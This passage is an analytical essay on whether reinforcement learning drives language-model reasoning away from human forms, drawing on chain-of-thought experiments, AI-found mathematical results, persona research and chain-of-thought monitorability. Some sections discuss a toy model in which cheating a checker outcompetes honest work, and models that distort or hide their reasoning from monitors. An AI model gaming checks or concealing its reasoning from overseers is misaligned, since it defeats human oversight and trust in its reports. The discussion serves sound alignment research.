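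They then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer at once. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the version that wrote no reasoning did about five points better on average. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned did 18 points better. In one task, the model has to transform a small grid of numbers, for instance by mirroring and cropping it. The model's accuracy improved while its chain of thought shrank to a general plan with none of the intermediate grids. But on geometry problems, it wrote out slopes and line equations and used them.

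Both measures can mislead. A model that finds the answer in the first tenth of its chain and spends the rest checking it gets a low CIR, although that first tenth was essential. A clear chain that mentions "the second row" without copying it out may fail the sufficiency test, though a human reader could look at the question. The comparison with models that wrote no reasoning is more convincing because it measures accuracy directly, and it confirms that some of the chains did not improve accuracy.

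How the model reasoned before training mattered here too. Tasks that scored high before training tended to score high afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. For eight tasks where both scores were near zero, Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini explain solutions as if to a student. They trained the model to imitate these explanations, without the final answers, and then applied RLVR.

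| Explanations imitated before RLVR | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Adding either score to the reward also improved both scores, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model can evidently earn an outcome reward with or without idle reasoning.

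When the written reasoning doesn't contribute to the answer, the computation happens inside the network, and the text reveals little about the method, whether it is fluent or gibberish. A network that mirrors a grid without writing it down may use a method any programmer would recognise, or a very odd one. But a network can do only a fixed amount of computation per token, so it has to write down intermediate results on long problems. That fits another finding by Yu and colleagues, that both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones can probably do more without writing.

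### An algorithm that nobody can run

Readers must be able to check a published proof without its author's private notes, so it gives a different view of a model's reasoning. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have been given more than 3,700. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

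The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ variables that can each be true or false. Each rule lists three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and at least one must hold. The task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies all the rules. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods reduce the exponent, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method can reduce it below $cn$ for some fixed positive number $c$.

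OpenAI's algorithm beats every such limit. For a puzzle with $m$ rules, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The number that multiplies $n$ in the exponent now shrinks towards zero as the number of variables grows, though extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and take logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for $2^{10{,}000}$. The algorithm also works for rules with any fixed number of conditions, and it counts the solutions as well as detecting them.

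The speed of the algorithm that refutes the hypothesis will never be of practical use, because the algorithm tries every assignment on any input a computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's settings that the faster of its two versions stops doing so only at $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

No test that runs the code could have distinguished this algorithm from the most naive one, because its advantage exists only in the proof. Training with a reward that depends on a proof checker can therefore favour ideas that training with a reward based on running programs never would.

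### How strange were the ideas?

Anthropic's model reached its own refutation on October 16. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. That is not much text for a problem that had stood for 27 years, only about 850 responses at the 16,384-token limit that Yue and colleagues used in their sampling tests. Unless many failed runs came first, this model's chance of finding the idea can't have been as low as one in a billion, whatever the base model's chance was.

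Two companies' models also found refutations independently within weeks of each other. That makes a one-off insight less likely, and suggests that any sufficiently capable system that knew the literature could by then have found a refutation. It doesn't quite rule out an idea foreign to human reasoning, because two networks with similar training could share the same unusual ways of reasoning.

The paper's 92 references give some hint of what its argument draws on. Several concern tensors, which are grids of numbers in three or more dimensions. In one of these, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved in 2024 that a conjecture about tensors and a conjecture about the hardness of the set cover problem can't both be true, so human researchers had already connected tensors to questions of this type. Three other references are about the octonions, a surprising subject for a paper on 3-SAT. The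 octonions are an eight-dimensional number system in which even $(ab)c$ and $a(bc)$ can differ. The list looks like an unusual combination of human mathematics, with nothing from outside it, though it doesn't show which works the argument depends on.

Fortnow's account of the result focuses on its consequences and doesn't judge how original the ideas are. How quickly people absorbed them is indirect evidence of that. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas behind the proof's constructions were their own. If specialists can rebuild a result in a month from familiar tools, its central ideas are not beyond human understanding.

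Nobody found the refutation earlier, most likely because few people were looking for one. Researchers mainly assumed the hypothesis to prove other problems hard, and a person who expects a conjecture to be true has little reason to spend years trying to refute it. A model can attempt thousands of open problems, and its failures don't hurt anyone's career, so it can try directions that look unpromising. This advantage comes from persistence and breadth as much as from a different way of thinking.

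### Proofs that experts struggle to read

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the release. A working group still plans to write a version that people can read in full. The repository Hexagon labels Anthropic's paper, which its researchers had edited with Claude's help, as understood by humans only in "some parts".

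Human proofs can be just as hard to read, so this is weak evidence of alien cognition. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked him for the intuition, he had none. He also never fully understood the original proof of the PCP theorem, one of the field's central results, and credits Irit Dinur with a better, later one. He thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does, so some of the obscurity comes from writing style, which training could change.

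Fortnow could follow every step of Håstad's manuscript but didn't recognise the idea. The definition of alien cognition doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of understanding. Lean, which both companies used to formalise their results, routinely allows one without the other. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps that obey rules people wrote, so in principle anyone can check any line. But a proof might have so many lines that no person ever sees why it works, and its plan would then not be human even though every step followed human rules.

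So far, the ETH proof seems to be on the human side of that line, since experts have found short, readable versions. But it is a selected case, because specialists worked hard on it due to the hypothesis's fame. Most of OpenAI's other manuscripts will get far less attention, and an idea in them that people can't digest could go unnoticed for years.

The finished proof also omits the search that led to it. Mathematicians don't publish their false starts, and a tidy argument may have come from a wild guess. To learn how the model arrived at the algorithm, researchers would have to read the 14 million tokens, about ten million words, and then find out whether the reasoning written there actually led the model to it.

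### Record curves from a 20-year-old idea

The search for unusual elliptic curves is an easier case because the people involved have said where the method came from. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2=x^3+ax+b$. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, leaving aside a finite number of exceptions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one with rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024.

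In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell used an anonymous account to announce a curve of rank 30 and then one of rank 31. Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten the old record in days. By November, people working with AI had found thousands of curves with ranks of at least 30 and three with a rank of at least 32. One of the three, posted by theHigherGeometer (2026), has two main coefficients of 71 and 106 digits, and its rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold.

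Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that all these curves come from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006. He discovered a surface that yields curves of high rank when sliced in the right way. Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about $10^{19}$ curves. They have had only three successes at rank 32, or roughly one in three billion billion.

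Elkies's surface narrows this search much as pretraining narrows a language model's. It reduces an unlimited number of equations to a family in which the good ones, rare overall, are common enough to find. Checking is also exact, since anyone with a curve and 32 independent solutions can confirm that its rank is at least 32 without knowing how the curve was found. AI searched quickly and persistently within a family that a human had constructed. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb calls AI "a real participant in the search" but credits a person with the geometric object behind the records.

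For decades Elkies's surface was the only useful one, but Li has found several others since August. Finding new surfaces is closer to a new method than another record would be, though it extends an existing idea and a person directed the work. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks that answering this would take "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected the August records to advertise a secret method that could produce curves of any rank. No such records followed, and Combes now sees no sign that any person or computer has such a method.

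### A new result or a new way of thinking?

The record curves are new answers, in the terms used for the AIME puzzle at the start. The algorithm for 3-SAT is a new procedure, and a far more important one than the shortcuts that small models learned in the experiments on combining skills. But it is written in ordinary mathematical notation, and other specialists soon produced their own versions. Neither result involves a new medium of thought or, as far as anyone has reported, concepts that mathematicians can't grasp. The closest parallel is with AlphaZero's chess ideas, which the grandmasters had missed but could learn.

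Some people discount results like these because the AI only recombined known techniques. Gasarch (2026, *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*) raised a version of this doubt when OpenAI settled a problem of Paul Erdős's in May 2026. By September he had dropped it, remarking that perhaps 99% of theorems use known mathematics. If he is right, recombination is typical of human mathematics and doesn't make a proof unimpressive, but it does make the autumn's results harder to treat as early signs of alien thought.

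These results also don't show what reinforcement learning contributed. Nobody outside the companies can compare these models with their base versions, because Anthropic describes its system only as an internal research model and OpenAI's is unreleased. Their training may have included reward from proof checkers, new pretraining data, worked proofs by experts, distillation from other models, or programs that coordinate many attempts at once. Any of these could have supplied the decisive step. To find out how much came from reward, someone would have to give the base model the same problem and the same 14 million tokens.

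## What follows for forecasts of alien minds?

Until someone runs such tests on the best models, forecasts about future ones rest mostly on argument. The argument that reinforcement learning will lead to alien cognition usually goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning is taking up a growing share of training.
2. It strengthens whatever earns reward.
3. An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so it doesn't favour human ways of reaching it.
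4. Therefore, as training continues, models' reasoning will drift away from human forms.

*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of this argument. It says that weak reinforcement learning may only select among the kinds of writer in a model's pretraining data. But strong reinforcement learning optimises for reward whether or not the result resembles any person, and the post asks whether this pushes models into "more alien, optimizer-like cognition".

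The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning starts with samples from a model of human text and can strengthen only what appears in them, so it improves reasoning that people already do or could easily follow.

Both sides can accept that reward strengthens what works, regardless of its form. They disagree about the drift, which doesn't follow from the three statements before it.

### Is reinforcement learning taking over?

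Reinforcement learning's share of training has probably grown so far. OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, so 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's company blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes public data on the scaling of reinforcement learning as thin. It adds that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient, so the amount of compute used is an unreliable guide to how much a model has learned from it.

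The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning may not keep growing. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how best to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the reinforcement learning share that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. But in the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16, and spending the same compute on more pretraining sometimes raised it more. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster under reinforcement learning, so the two stages partly complement each other.

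*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a similar result mathematically. In its model, the best allocation gives pretraining the largest share of compute, while reinforcement learning's share first rises with the compute budget and then falls. Both studies are a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning will crowd out pretraining, though neither predicts what companies will do.

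A large share of compute also doesn't necessarily give reinforcement learning a large influence. In forum discussions, some people argue that pretraining provides a learning signal at every token, while reinforcement learning provides one reward for a response of perhaps 1,000 tokens. To provide as many signals as pretraining, reinforcement learning would have to process 1,000 times as many tokens, or 99.9% of the total. By this count, a model trained with half its compute on reinforcement learning is still overwhelmingly a product of pretraining.

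Counting signals is a poor way to measure influence, though. Many pretraining signals concern only wording, and a single reward changes the probabilities of all 1,000 tokens. Current models also write better code than one would expect if they only imitated the code they learned from. The count does show that nobody can infer how a model thinks from how its developer divided the budget.

### Why an indifferent reward doesn't cause drift

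If a reward doesn't favour human reasoning, it might seem that human reasoning should gradually wear away. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows why this is wrong in a simple case. The research group's model has three possible responses. Each has an adjustable score $\theta_i$, which determines its probability $\pi_i$, and earns a reward $r_i$. With exact gradients, the scores change at the rate

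$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose response $a$ uses a familiar method, $b$ uses a strange one, both earn a reward of 1, and the third response fails. The two methods have the same advantage, but the score of $a$ rises faster if the model uses it more often. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=(\pi_a-\pi_b)(1-\bar r)$$

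This is positive whenever $a$ is more common and some responses still fail. So if a base model uses a human method 999 times for every use of a strange one, a reward that is indifferent between them makes the human method even more dominant. (The ideal solution with a KL penalty, by contrast, keeps the proportions of correct methods fixed.)

Sampling adds an element of chance. When Geodesic simulated training with few samples per step, runs that started with two equally common methods ended very differently, depending on which method the first few samples used. Chance could favor an unfamiliar method in this way, but mainly if that method was already about as common as the alternative, and it doesn't push training steadily away from human reasoning.

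An unfamiliar method can overtake a familiar one if it earns more reward. Geodesic also simulated a model that can do tasks honestly, which works 80% of the time, or cheat the checker, which always works. With enough training, cheating wins even if the model first learns to do the tasks honestly, but this can take a very long time. If nearly all responses start out using the 80% method and a fraction $\varepsilon$ use the perfect one, the equation above implies that the perfect method takes about $2.5/\varepsilon$ units of training time to reach half of all responses, so it takes 1,000 times as long if it starts 1,000 times rarer.

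Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove anything about language models, and this one leaves out the shared parameters that let practice on one problem help with another. But it does expose a gap in the argument for drift, which must also assume that some non-human methods get more reward than the human ones and that training can find them.

Better non-human methods of reasoning probably exist. AlphaZero found chess ideas that world champions had missed. Human reasoning developed for brains with small working memories and for explaining things to other people, so it is unlikely to suit a large network perfectly. It is much less clear whether training can find better methods.

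### Can small steps add up to a long distance?

Suppose an alien method differs from a human one by ten changes, and the model finds each change once in 1,000 tries after making the earlier ones. Finding all ten takes about $10\times1{,}000=10{,}000$ tries if every change raises the reward, but about $1{,}000^{10}=10^{30}$ if only the finished method does.

The best reply to the claim that pretraining keeps models close to human reasoning is that each success in reinforcement learning changes what the model samples next. The first samples may all be ordinary, but repeated changes can take the model far from where it started, even if each sample stays close to what the current model would usually produce. The macro steps in the letter-rewriting experiment are a small example.

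But the calculation assumes that every change pays. The number of tries depends mostly on the longest run of changes that bring no extra reward until the last of them is in place:

| Which changes raise the reward | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Each of the ten | 10,000 |
| Eight singly, and two only together | about 1 million |
| Seven singly, and three only together | about 1 billion |
| Only all ten together | $10^{30}$ |

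DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, which would be enough for a pair of changes but not for a group of three. Even if the intermediate changes are harmless, a rare variant that gets no more reward than the usual method tends to become rarer, as in Geodesic's equation. Changes that temporarily make the model worse are even harder to reach.

Nobody knows how often a path of small improvements leads from human methods to very different ones, but some kinds of change seem much easier to reach than others. Under a length limit or a penalty for long answers, each routine line a model leaves out helps immediately. A new notation or concept usually takes extra work before it helps. A mathematician may write pages of definitions before they shorten any proof, and a model that invents a private symbol halfway through a solution gains nothing until it can use the symbol correctly.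 Small steps therefore seem more likely to produce heavily abbreviated human reasoning than new concepts, at least when the reward depends only on answers.

Abbreviation could still make reasoning hard to follow. A reader might follow ten changes as they arrived but not recognise the final version if they saw it alone. Developers who save copies of a model during training could use them to retrace the changes, which would be impossible if the method had appeared all at once.

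The chess experiment gives mixed evidence about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretraining. After training, the model often played some correct moves on hard puzzles that it had almost never played before. Training therefore did more than strengthen the moves the model already favoured, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. The puzzles came from Lichess, a website where people solve them, so the correct moves the model learned were not foreign to people, even though the model had rarely played them.

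### A starting point that moves

Newer models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, whereas the opposing argument treats human text as a fixed starting point. Suppose an unusual habit appears in one in 1,000 of a base model's responses, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in two. If the trained model then writes a tenth of the relevant text for the next base model, and that model fits its data well, the habit will appear in about 5% of its responses. It would then take about 20 tries on average to produce the habit once, instead of 1,000. The next round of reinforcement learning can start near where the last one ended, and the process can repeat.

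The effect depends on which text the new model learns from. People mostly publish models' finished answers, in clear prose or working code, and tend to keep what they can understand. OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' chains of thought since it released o1-preview in 2024. Public text written by AI may therefore pass on a model's conclusions without its way of reaching them. A developer can also train on its own models' chains of thought, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into smaller models, and this would pass on an unfamiliar style much more directly.

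So the moving prior weakens the opposing argument but does little to support the forecast. Distance from human text becomes a poor guide to what later models can reach, but each generation must still discover something unusual to have anything unusual to pass on. If developers select for readable reasoning, the same process could make later models' reasoning easier to read.

### Reasoning that stays inside the network

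Both arguments so far concern what models write. The limit on search applies less well to what happens inside the network. A model has to sample a new line of argument to write it, but an update can change how the network arrives at a token without the model ever sampling a different one, because the gradient passes through every internal step that contributed to that token. The change is still local, since it adjusts a network that pretraining built.

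Pretraining also increases how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the network's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can instead make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with ability without written reasoning.

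These results don't fully support either side. Pretraining on human text keeps a model's writing close to human writing, while better pretraining also lets the model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. But this shift comes from pretraining and architecture, so it isn't an example of reward driving reasoning away from human forms.

An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, passes each token through its layers once. A looped or recurrent-depth transformer runs its internal state through some of its layers several times before producing the next token, so it can do longer calculations without writing out the steps. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra but also made it reveal less of its thinking. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly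 a looped transformer.

There is an incentive to reason in internal states instead of words, because internal states can carry more information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each could carry up to 64,000. The network surely uses far less than that, but putting an idea into words still discards most of the internal state. People call this dense internal reasoning "neuralese", and Chivers (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* that it can make models faster and also more opaque.

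Neuralese would be a new medium of thought that readers couldn't follow directly, but the reasoning method could still be familiar. For example, a network might do textbook long division entirely inside its layers. To tell an unfamiliar method from a hidden familiar one, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity, as they did with AlphaZero.

### Do human characters survive heavy training?

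Much of the debate about alien minds is about character rather than technique. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, makes the most detailed case for expecting human-like models. In this view, a model learns to simulate many different characters in pretraining, because predicting what people write requires modelling what they believe and want. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character, and its traits explain most of what the system does.

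Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from inside the networks. Tools that identify internal features in a base model usually still work after further training. In one comparison they cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the further-trained model. The direction in a network's activity that marks the Assistant's identity also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. Marks and colleagues admit that this evidence may be biased, because features carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

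Other evidence shows that training does more than pick a character. It can also change the model's predictions where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the rest of an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model gave a probability of 88% to the outcome leading to the puzzle and 1% to the other. Over many variants of this test, the base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

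They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than alien drives. They are less sure about reasoning. If a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thoughts, the text should stay readable. But if it treats the text as scratch work for producing the Assistant's answer, their theory doesn't predict what the text will look like. They also accept that much more reinforcement learning could make the theory less accurate, since game-playing networks learned to pursue goals without any human characters to draw on. They hadn't noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they hadn't measured it.

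Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more doubtful. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence does, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles or generalises from them as a person would. He discusses persona selection as a way to use pretraining to give a model good values, but thinks it may not survive further optimisation. A model that starts with well-meaning thoughts and then trains on very hard objectives can learn to distort those thoughts to justify whatever achieves them. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

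This is a serious worry, but bending one's principles to reach a goal is a familiar human failing. The example shows how a selected character could become untrustworthy under pressure in a way readers would recognise. It isn't evidence that something unrecognisable would replace that character. Despite the essay's title, most of Pachocki's argument concerns values, monitoring and the speed of progress, and he offers little reason to expect foreign methods of reasoning.

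*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a sympathetic reply on LessWrong, objects to Pachocki's description of Anthropic's approach as choosing a persona and calls it "sculpting a new thing" instead. Marks and colleagues partly agree, since they write about refining the Assistant and adding new kinds of AI character to the training text. They also think text about earlier AI systems could give later ones a character to build on. If so, a model could get a stable character from its training text without resembling any particular human.

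Pachocki also warns that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning. The reply points out that he doesn't discuss recurrent depth, changes in training environments, or the many texts about monitoring that models now read in training. None of these factors requires alien cognition. For example, a model that writes misleading English to satisfy a monitor is reasoning in a way people understand.

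The April post on LessWrong goes further than Pachocki by treating the loss of readable and faithful chains of thought as the clearest evidence that strong reinforcement learning breaks the persona picture. But strange wording may be mostly noise left over from training, in which case we could learn little from it about the character or method behind it. The post is stronger at the end, where it asks at what point the transition from selecting personas to something more alien would occur and how anyone could measure it.

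### Methods, goals and ability

Forecasts of alien minds often combine three predictions that can come true separately: that a model will use alien methods, that it will have alien goals, and that it will have superhuman ability.

An AI can be unlike people in its results, its reasoning or its goals without being unlike them in all three. The record elliptic curves are superhuman results, but they were found with a human technique. A chess engine can use ideas that no grandmaster has had while pursuing a goal that people easily understand. A model could also reason in plain English about how to pursue a goal nobody wanted it to have. Pachocki makes the related point that an AI's abilities can make it very useful or very dangerous without surpassing people's at everything.

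Pretraining may also limit goals more than methods. In Geodesic's last simulation, two motives lead to equally good work in training but to different behaviour in new situations. Because both earn the same reward, the motive that is more common at the start wins, and the training results don't show which one it was. An unfamiliar method can earn more reward by solving more problems, so the starting point matters less for methods than for motives that lead to the same work.

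The limit on methods therefore gives little protection against the other two outcomes. A system that used only human methods could still far outperform people by working faster, trying more ideas and running many copies at once. And if reinforcement learning did lead to alien methods, that alone wouldn't show that the model's goals had changed.

### What would favour each side?

The most informative experiment would give the same long course of reinforcement learning to base models pretrained on different texts. If reward determines how models reason, they should converge on similar methods, including some that appeared in none of the texts. Each model should instead keep methods from its own texts if pretraining determines how it reasons. In a small-scale version by Zhao and colleagues, the solution format that came to dominate was always one from the pretraining data, but the training runs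 were short.

Geodesic proposes an easier test. Researchers would teach a model a harmless habit that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling bugs in code "goblins" in its chain of thought. They would vary how common the habit was at the start and see whether it survived reinforcement learning. If common habits persist and rare ones disappear, the equation for an indifferent reward describes language models reasonably well. If common habits fade too, something in training is actively replacing them.

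| What researchers could measure | Result favouring drift | Result favouring the limit |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the base model is to use the trained model's methods, ignoring differences in wording | Keeps falling as training continues | Falls at first, then levels off |
| Whether experts can follow the methods after someone fills in the missing steps | Fewer can with each generation | Most still can |
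| Share of internal features that the base model lacks | Grows with the amount of reinforcement learning | Stays near 1% |
| Whether new methods develop through a series of rewarded steps | Long series lead to new concepts | Series end in shortcuts for known steps |

A trained model can differ from its base in tone and length while using the same method, so raw probabilities would exaggerate how much its reasoning has changed. Experts might fail to follow a method just because the model explains it badly. A teaching test like the one Schut and colleagues gave the chess grandmasters would be more convincing than asking experts whether a solution looks strange.

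Better scores, odd vocabulary and shorter chains of thought wouldn't settle the question, because both sides can explain them. draganover asks all the leading developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of task the models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Those figures would show how much thinking the models no longer write out, but researchers would still have to look inside the networks to find out what kind of thinking it is.
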